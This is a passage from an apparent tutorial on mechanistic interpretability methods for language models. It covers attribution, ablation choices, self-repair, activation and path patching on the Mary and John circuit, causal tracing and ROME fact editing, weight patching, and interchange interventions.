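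When an answer includes several steps of written reasoning, the last token may depend on an intermediate result that the model wrote itself, which in turn depends on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces credit back through these generated tokens. On two question-answering datasets, this method beat attributing the output directly in all 40 comparisons using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%.

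AttnLRP is therefore a reasonable default for Llama models, where it did best in deletion tests and on verb agreement. The case would be stronger if more of the evidence came from groups with no stake in the method. Two of its developers also worked on the verb agreement study, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* had already adopted AttnLRP as its main method.

### From tokens to components

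Input attribution can show that the answer to the Mary and John prompt depends on the second "John", but not which head detects the repetition or which one copies "Mary". By definition, gradients and integrated gradients give the same input scores for any two networks that compute the same function, even if one does the work in layer 2 and the other in layer 10. LRP's scores can differ between such networks, but the multiplication example shows that the difference may come only from the order of the arithmetic. To score internal components, researchers apply the same calculus to activations, as in attribution patching and its relatives EAP-IG and RelP. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identifies attribution patching as gradient × input under another name.

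Token scores can still narrow the search by suggesting which positions the relevant heads may read from and which words to change in a counterfactual prompt. They can also reveal unexpected dependences. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues found that a question-classification model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Gradient-based attribution scores are most informative when the output is a contrast between two specific tokens, the baseline matches the question, and the method has done well on a similar model. With integrated gradients, one should also check that the scores add up to the change in output. On a short prompt, replacing each word in turn and rerunning the model is often simpler. Attribution is more useful on prompts of thousands of tokens, where it can pick out a few candidates for the same test. Replacing a candidate with another plausible word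 is better than deleting it, because the prompt stays natural.

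## Switching components off

Lenses, probes and attribution scores all produce candidates. The most direct way to test a candidate is ablation, which means running the model again with an uninformative value in place of the component's output and measuring how much worse the model does:

effect of ablation = performance of the intact model − performance with the component ablated

The answer depends heavily on which uninformative value one chooses.

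### What to put in the component's place

Four choices are common enough to have names.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it leaves in place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing | What if the component added nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of reference prompts | Whatever is the same in all the reference prompts | What if the output didn't vary between those prompts? |
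| Resample | The component's output on another prompt, drawn at random | A realistic output, but for the wrong prompt | What if the component responded to an unrelated prompt? |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones | Any constant part that later components rely on | How well could the model do with no information about the prompt from this component? |

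Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. A head outputs 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. A later component subtracts 10 and multiplies by 3, so the right name always scores 3 higher than the wrong one. The loss in the table is the negative logarithm of the right name's probability, with only the two names considered.

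| Head's output | Logit difference, answer "Mary" | Logit difference, answer "John" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact: 11 or 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Zero ablation: 0 | −30 | 30 | 15.00 |
| Mean ablation: 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Resample ablation: 11 or 9 at random | 3 or −3 | 3 or −3 | 1.55 |

All three ablations reduce the average logit difference to 0, but zero ablation produces more than twenty times the loss of mean ablation. Zero is an extreme value for this head because the later component always subtracts 10. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for this reason, and found its results noisy in practice. Resampling raises the loss more than mean ablation does because it makes the model assign high probability to the wrong answer half the time, while mean ablation leaves the two answers equally likely. The optimal constant here equals the mean, 10, but in a less symmetrical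 model the two can be far apart.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or pushes it into a state that never occurred in training. All four ablations delete the same information, since none of the replacements depends on the prompt. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random, so its average loss can't be lower than the loss for the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Optimal ablation therefore does the least damage of the four, and any extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing.

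### The Mary and John task under different ablations

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn on the Mary and John task. They measured damage as the divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, where 0 means no change. For the last row, they replaced each output with its value on a matched prompt containing three unrelated names, which is a form of activation patching.

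| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 89% | 1.00 |

For the median component, then, spoofing caused almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation. The methods also rank components differently, so a head can look important under one method and unimportant under another.

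One reason is that a head may have a large constant output, like the invented head above. Zero ablation removes the constant part and mean ablation keeps it.

The choice of reference prompts also matters, for the same reason as the choice of counterfactual prompt. Averaging over Mary and John prompts preserves the signal that some name has occurred twice, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names instead. They also averaged separately within each sentence template to preserve information about grammar. In Li and Janson's tests, the average damage across all components was nearly the same for the two sets of reference prompts (0.0405 and 0.0412), so the choice probably matters mainly for heads that do the same thing on every prompt in the task.

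Li and Janson offer further evidence for optimal ablation from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. When they used the older methods to ablate everything outside a circuit, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections for which the damage was 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the original by only 29%. They conclude that the older methods had penalised a good circuit for spoofing. However, constants tuned on a task may also activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for it. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks. If it does happen, some of the performance credited to the circuit could come from the tuned constants.

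### Large drops and random controls

Almost any damage makes a model worse, so a large drop in performance means little without a comparison. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's MLP blocks one at a time, the model still did the Mary and John task well except when they removed the first block. Every later layer depends on that block's output, so removing it might ruin any task, and the drop is no reason to think that the block does anything specific to names.

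The basic control is to ablate random components of the same kind and number, taken from the same layers and given the same type of replacement. Suppose that removing ten chosen heads lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. If random sets of ten heads lower it to 65% on average, the choice of heads hardly mattered. With enough random sets, one can calculate how unusual the drop is:

*p* = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as much damage) / (1 + number of random sets)

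If 3 out of 99 random sets do at least as much damage, *p* is 0.04. The calculation is valid only on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads, because the ten most damaging heads out of 144 will rank highest partly by chance. A stricter control also matches the size of the components' outputs, since replacing a large vector usually changes the residual stream more than replacing a small one.

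Such controls can overturn a result, as removing random directions did for INLP in the BERT experiments.

One also has to test other tasks, because switching off random components doesn't show whether the chosen ones have a more general job. If switching off the same ten heads also lowers the score on subject-verb agreement by 30 points, they probably do something that both tasks need. This check is as necessary for whole circuits as for single heads.

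### When later components compensate

The absence of a drop is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues removed the three name-copying heads with little effect on the logit difference. They then looked for the heads that were now writing the answer and picked the eight with the largest direct effects. In the intact model, four of these backup heads already behaved much like the three removed heads. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

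Suppose that a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and that later heads contribute more once it is gone.

| Source | Intact model | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later heads | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The later heads recover 1.2, so the measured drop is 0.8. The formula for self-repair also gives 1.2, since −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2. Ranking heads by the measured drop would put this head below one that contributes 1.0 and has no backup. Accuracy would not change, because the right name still has the higher score. Holding the later heads at their original outputs would give the full drop of 2.0.

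The 0.8 still correctly measures the head's total effect, but it is a mistake to treat it as the head's contribution to the answer.

McGrath and colleagues, who called this compensation the "hydra effect", removed whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* removed single heads instead, on ordinary text and in several families of models. The models showed some self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly. When the same head was removed, the rest of the model might make up very little of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

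Self-repair happens partly because some components normally work against others. On the Mary and John task, two late heads push down the name that the name-copying heads promote, and they push less when the name-copying heads are switched off. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

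MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed head. *Explorations* removed one late head from Llama-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Which neurons compensated varied between prompts. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

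Even normalisation contributes, because removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, and rescaling then magnifies everything that remains:

new score = (old score − head's contribution) × (old scale / new scale)

Suppose a head contributes 0.1 to a total score of 10, and the ratio of the scales is 1.02. Removing the head gives a new score of 9.9 × 1.02 ≈ 10.1, so the right token's score rises even though the head was helpful. *Explorations* found real cases of this with zero ablation, using a head in Pythia-160M that had no later heads or MLP blocks to respond to its removal. For another head in that layer, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 91% under resampling. On average, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but this figure is rough because the ratios varied so much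 that they needed capping at 0% and 100%.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. However, normalisation and opposing components can produce self-repair without dropout. Some backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is missing, so they seem to be more than spares. *Explorations* speculates that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it removes the signal that the job is still needed. In support of this, the backup heads started copying names when they received the residual stream that the earlier name-copying heads normally read.

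Redundancy can hide a component's importance even when no other component adapts to its removal. GPT-2 small still worked when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP block after the first, but it failed when they removed all of those blocks together. Ablating components in groups helps reveal redundancy, but there are too many possible groups to test them all, and random groups can miss the important ones. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of their circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two still performed similarly. When they searched for the worst subsets instead, they found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

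### Activations that the model never produces

An ablated model may also fail because later components receive an input unlike any they received in training. Li and Janson note that nearly every internal intervention is, strictly, off-distribution. The other activations in a layer usually determine a neuron's activation almost exactly, so changing it alone creates a combination that no prompt would produce.

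Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with four numbers, where the sign of the output determines the model's decision:

output = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + (*h*₃ + *h*₄)/2

One input gives activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) and an output of 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and an output of −1. On ordinary inputs *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so they cancel and don't affect the output. Yet replacing *h*₂ with its average of 2 makes the output 0 in both cases, which makes *h*₂ look essential. Replacing both *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their averages leaves the outputs at 1 and −1.

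Swapping activations can mislead in the same way. Replacing the first input's *h*₂ with the second's gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, the answer expected if *h*₂ carried the decision. Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in real models, but a weaker version of the problem can occur without it.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, one substitutes a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and one, distributed alignment search, swaps a part of the activation identified through training. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three interventions, the altered activations were farther from ordinary activations than comparable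 sets of ordinary activations were from each other.

Some of this divergence is harmless because later layers ignore it. Divergence becomes a problem when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the intervention. They propose adding a penalty when training the intervention, to pull each edited activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the intended properties. In a small artificial network, a version of this penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance with no loss of accuracy. The penalty works only for trained interventions, so it doesn't help with zero, mean or resample ablation.

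Distance may also be the wrong thing to measure. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. They then tried to identify those interventions by their distance from ordinary activations. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because the pathway let a small change in activations change the model's choice.

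Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. Their test reruns the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. A version that also accounts for combinations did better in most cases but was still unreliable.

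In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard types relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. This is only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways the same check detected at most 2.6% of the cases where only the combination was abnormal. The interventions Liu and Chen tested were also designed to produce a different answer, whereas an ablation is meant to remove information. For ablation, the most useful estimate is still Li and Janson's gap between optimal ablation and the other methods, although it also includes harm from false but ordinary information, such as the name from another prompt.

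### When an ablation is informative

Switching off a component gives good evidence that a task depends on it if performance drops much more than it does for matched random components, the drop also occurs on new prompts, and other tasks are mostly unaffected. The drop should also appear under more than one kind of replacement. With mean ablation, the reference prompts must vary in the information the component is thought to carry. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed, to keep the model closer to its normal state.

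If switching off a component doesn't lower performance, one should check the logit difference as well as accuracy, measure the component's direct effect, and switch it off together with its likely backups. A component that still makes no difference is probably unimportant on the prompts tested. *Explorations* argues that self-repair is less of a problem for finding a circuit than for measuring how much each part contributes, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even after partial repair.

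Ablation is poor at identifying what a component does. In the invented three-component model at the start, removing the component that flags the repetition lowered the logit difference by 2, and so did removing the one that copies "Mary". Telling them apart requires replacing their outputs with values that carry different information and seeing which answer the model gives.

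## Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. The model's new answer can show what information the component was passing on.

A basic experiment on the Mary and John task has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, in which John gives the apple, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt, in which Mary gives the apple, and record the logit difference.
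3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved towards its clean value.
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery:

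effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. If the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the counterfactual run, and the patch raises the −3 to 1, the effect is (1 + 3)/(3 + 3) ≈ 0.67.

One can also swap in the other direction, putting the counterfactual activation into the clean run to see whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising, although neither needs random noise.

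### What each direction finds

Heimersheim and Nanda show why the direction of patching matters with a circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which C computes the answer from the outputs of A and B. Suppose A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. C computes either "A and B" or "A or B", and its output is 1 for the right answer.

| Patch | State of A and B | C = A and B | C = A or B |
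|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the counterfactual run | 1, 0 | 0 (no change) | 1 (answer restored) |
| Counterfactual A into the clean run | 0, 1 | 0 (answer lost) | 1 (no change) |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C changes the answer every time. Putting clean activations into the counterfactual run therefore finds all three components of the OR circuit, but only C in the AND circuit, because restoring one input leaves the other at 0. Putting counterfactual activations into the clean run finds all three components of the AND circuit, but only C in the OR circuit, because either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. In real models, a head that requires the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND, and backup heads behave like an OR.

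Using both directions solves these two cases, but not every combination of them. Suppose A has a backup, A′, and C computes "(A or A′) and B". Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still 0, and disrupting A alone does nothing because A′ is still 1. A then looks irrelevant in both directions, and only patching several components at once can reveal its role.

Clean-to-counterfactual patching also favours late components. An activation stored at layer 10 of the clean run reflects the first nine layers' processing of the clean prompt. Patching it into the counterfactual run can restore the answer even if none of the earlier components it depended on are patched. A set of components that restores the answer may therefore be only a cross-section of the circuit.

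### Choosing the counterfactual

A patch can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can locate the components that process the leader's identity, but not those that make the model answer with a country, since the model uses those for both prompts.

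The Mary and John prompt allows several counterfactuals, each of which tests for something else:

| Counterfactual | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | The answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | The answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | None | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Tom … Ruth gave | None | All the names, and whether one occurs twice |

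The choice of which names to change in the prompt can determine which heads a search finds. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed only the second "John", they found at most one of the three heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

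Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the input for finding out what each component tracks, and large ones for checking a finished circuit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes small changes to multiple-choice questions. One counterfactual swaps the letter of the right option and another swaps its content, which separates choosing an answer from naming it. Results depend heavily on the counterfactual, so the benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes one for each example before comparing methods.

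The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, matched token counts for Python code. They wrote 45 short functions and made two variants of each, one with a misleading comment or name ("odd" for "even") and one with a changed line of code. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often followed the misleading words instead of the code. Patching the residual stream in both directions showed that the conflict affected the predicted output at the changed words in early layers, at a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers.

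### Noise and metrics

Some researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of the important words instead of writing a counterfactual prompt. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of ordinary starting vectors. This method is convenient for a subject like "the Space Needle", for which a replacement with the same number of tokens may be hard to find.

Zhang and Nanda found that noise and token replacement identify different heads on the Mary and John task, whichever metric they used. They suspect that noise breaks parts of the model as well as hiding the name. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After token replacement, these heads attended just as selectively to the other name, but after noise they split their attention between the two (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention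 recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (an effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than usual. Noise doesn't always make a computation look more localised than it is, since token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did on some arithmetic tasks.

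The choice of metric can also hide components. In Zhang and Nanda's counterfactual runs, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and this metric missed one of the two heads that push "Mary" down. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the probability was 0.0005 and the metric missed both heads. The logit difference detected both heads in each case because it can keep falling when the probability is near zero.

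Probability also makes equal contributions look unequal. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability. Accuracy is worse for exploration because it does not register changes too small to alter the top answer.

The logit difference also has a flaw. If a patch destroys all information about the names, the counterfactual logit difference rises from −3 to 0, and the normalised formula gives an effect of 0.5 even though the patch supplied nothing in favour of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda, who trust this metric most, therefore advise checking each name's score separately.

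### Path patching and the Mary and John circuit

Patching a component changes the input of everything after it, so the result doesn't show which later component made use of the change. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to the connection between a sender and a chosen receiver:

1. Run both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's counterfactual output. Hold all other heads at their clean outputs, and record the input that now reaches the receiver.
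3. Run the clean prompt once more, give only the receiver that altered input, and let everything after it compute as usual.

The drop in the logit difference measures how much the model depends on that connection. Wang and colleagues took the counterfactual outputs from prompts with three unrelated names and worked backwards from the answer.

Wang and colleagues began with the final scores as the receiver. Three late heads had a large positive effect, and on average they put 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed many names through each head's output-value matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads.

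Next they asked what directs the name movers' attention, and used the name movers' queries as the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. Disrupting them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Repeating the procedure on these four heads led to earlier ones that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has seven types of head:

| Type | Position where it writes | What it attends to | Role |
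|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals the repetition and where the first "John" was |
| Induction | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | The second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
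| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Varies | Copies a name when the name movers are missing |

Patching also showed that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence, and that the position matters more. Wang and colleagues then patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position was different. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with a different name but the same position did less than 8% as much damage.

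If the circuit is right, the model should struggle when "Mary" also occurs twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. Adding another "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also did not establish what determines the S-inhibition heads' attention. In GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that wrote the answer didn't attend to the names, so the larger model may work differently.

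### Where facts are stored

The best-known use of patching is to locate factual associations in a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's token embeddings, then restored one clean activation at a time, a method they called causal tracing.

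Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt.

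They tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP block's output matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the block's average neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, and the value *v* is an output vector that makes the model give a new answer. ROME then makes the edit

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, and the factor *C*⁻¹ keeps the effect on other keys small. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. It seemed to follow that tracing had found where the facts were.

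Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that this success left open whether edits elsewhere would work equally well. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, edited the fact at each of those layers, and scored how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer:

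rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between edit score and tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

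These figures partly reflect a ceiling, since ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, which is nearly the same setup as tracing itself.

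Hase and colleagues still think tracing correctly locates where the forward pass carries information about a fact, but that editing depends on where a change can best override that information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a mechanism. In many layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as changing activations along one direction, and such a direction probably exists in any MLP block that lies between the components actually involved. The edit can therefore succeed in a block that normally plays no part in recalling the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after finding that edits optimised for each location worked no better at the location researchers had proposed than at random ones.

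Others questioned the tracing result itself. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once because single layers had little effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. When they replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 nearly vanished. The choice of metric also affected the evidence for the subject's last token, whose total effect with noise was 1.74 times that of the subject's middle tokens by probability, but only 0.77 times by logit difference.

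Newer models still show the original pattern on average. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two models that fill in masked words in any order. In all four, the early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject stood out. The tracing again used noise and groups of layers, but two other methods, removing MLP blocks and computing a gradient-based score, identified the same location, which makes the result more credible.

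The pattern is much less stable for individual facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many facts don't show it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt is worded. These are only a few examples, but if tracing found where a fact is stored, rephrasing the prompt shouldn't change the layer.

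Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) does so separately for each model, and finds that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. The alternatives seem to be better. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer and found that one fixed layer per model usually edits nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On facts from Wikipedia biographies, where the differences were largest, the accuracy of the edits was:

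| Layer chosen by | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Using the best fixed layer | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Some evidence does support editing the layers that tracing identifies. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of a Gemma 3 model beat editing its last three layers on four of five measures. But most of the margins were under half a point, and the last three layers are a weak baseline.

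Tracing therefore gives reasonable evidence that early and middle MLP blocks help recall facts when they process the end of the subject's name. It is a poor guide to which layer holds a particular fact, and successfully editing a layer doesn't confirm that the fact was there.

### From activations to weights

Activation patching also can't distinguish a component that computes something from one that only passes it on. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) swaps weights between two models, instead of activations between two prompts, to find the weights responsible for the computation.

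They start with a base model and a version of it that has learned to follow instructions. Both get the same prompt, for example one that asks for an answer in capital letters. Sun and colleagues then copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, and measure how much of the difference between the models this removes. Since the task is open-ended, they can't use the score of a single token. They first find the direction in which an instruction moves the tuned model's residual stream, and then measure how closely the base model's residual stream matches it:

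effect = (match after the swap − match in the base model) / (match in the tuned model − match in the base model)

For comparison, activations were also copied from the tuned model to the base model on the same prompt. If a head has identical weights in both models, copying its weights has no effect, but copying its activation can still have a large effect because the activation depends on the outputs of earlier tuned components.

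The two methods found different components in Llama 3.2 3B. On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring only those heads to the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons form the instruction signal and the heads gather it and pass it on.

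They also traced which neurons feed into the top 20 heads. On average, weight patching had also picked out 35% of the neurons they found for each head, and 54% for the best-matching head. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because both rankings multiply the change in a neuron's weights by a gradient, so neurons that changed a lot during tuning can rank highly in both.

Weight patching can only find differences between the two models. If the base model already had neurons that recognise capital letters and tuning did not change them, they would score zero however much the behaviour depended on them. The method also needs a reliable direction for the behaviour, which Sun and colleagues found for only six of the tasks in their benchmark. Within these limits, it comes closer than activation patching to identifying the weights that implement an ability.

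### Designing a patching experiment

Patching works best when the two prompts differ in one known respect and have the same number of tokens, and the model gives the expected answer to each. Replacing tokens is usually better than adding noise because it keeps each stored activation typical of normal inputs, although the patched run can still combine activations that never occur together.

A sensible order is to patch the residual stream first, which takes few runs, then single heads and MLP blocks, and finally the paths between them. In large models, attribution patching can estimate the effects beforehand. If patching single layers has little effect but patching a group of layers has a large one, the result is evidence about the group as a whole and doesn't single out its middle layer.

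A large effect is convincing if it appears with more than one counterfactual and on new prompts, and if each answer's score moves as expected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching in activations from unrelated prompts as a control. If these activations have the same effect, something other than the component's information about the task changed the answer.

A small effect from patching one component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, unless one has also patched in both directions between the two prompts and patched the component together with its likely backups. The effect may also be small because the two prompts don't differ in what the component tracks.

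## Intervening on a direction within a layer

Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole output, or the whole residual stream at one token. That vector can hold many variables. When a model adds 17 and 25, the residual stream at the last token may contain both numbers, the sum of their last digits and part of the answer. Replacing the vector with one from another addition problem changes all of these together, so the result can't show which mattered. To find out, researchers swap only part of the vector.

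### Interchange interventions

A partial swap tests a prediction derived from a proposed algorithm. In school addition, for example, one adds the units digits, writes down the last digit of the sum, and carries a 1 to the tens column if the sum is 10 or more. The carry is therefore a variable that is either 0 or 1.

Suppose the model is running 17 + 25, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Papers on this method call this prompt the base. A second prompt, the source, supplies the replacement activation. Let it be 13 + 24, where the carry is 0 and the answer is 37. If one gives the base the source's carry, the algorithm adds 1 + 2 + 0 to get 3 tens and keeps the units digit 2, so its answer becomes 32. An interchange intervention makes the corresponding swap inside the network, and the answer depends on what the swapped part contained:

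| Contents of the swapped part | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 42 |
| Only the carry | 32 |
| Everything about the problem | 37 |

An answer of 32 is informative because it is wrong for both prompts, so the network can't have produced it just by solving one of them.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such predictions that come true:

IIA = pairs of prompts on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs

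A swap that has no effect on the model's output can still have a fairly high IIA. With random digits, about half of all pairs have the same carry, and for those pairs the algorithm predicts no change. An IIA of 50% for the carry would therefore not be evidence that the direction encodes the carry.

If the two agree under every intervention of this kind, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The formal condition is that two routes lead to the same place:

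translation of (network after the swap) = algorithm after the translated swap

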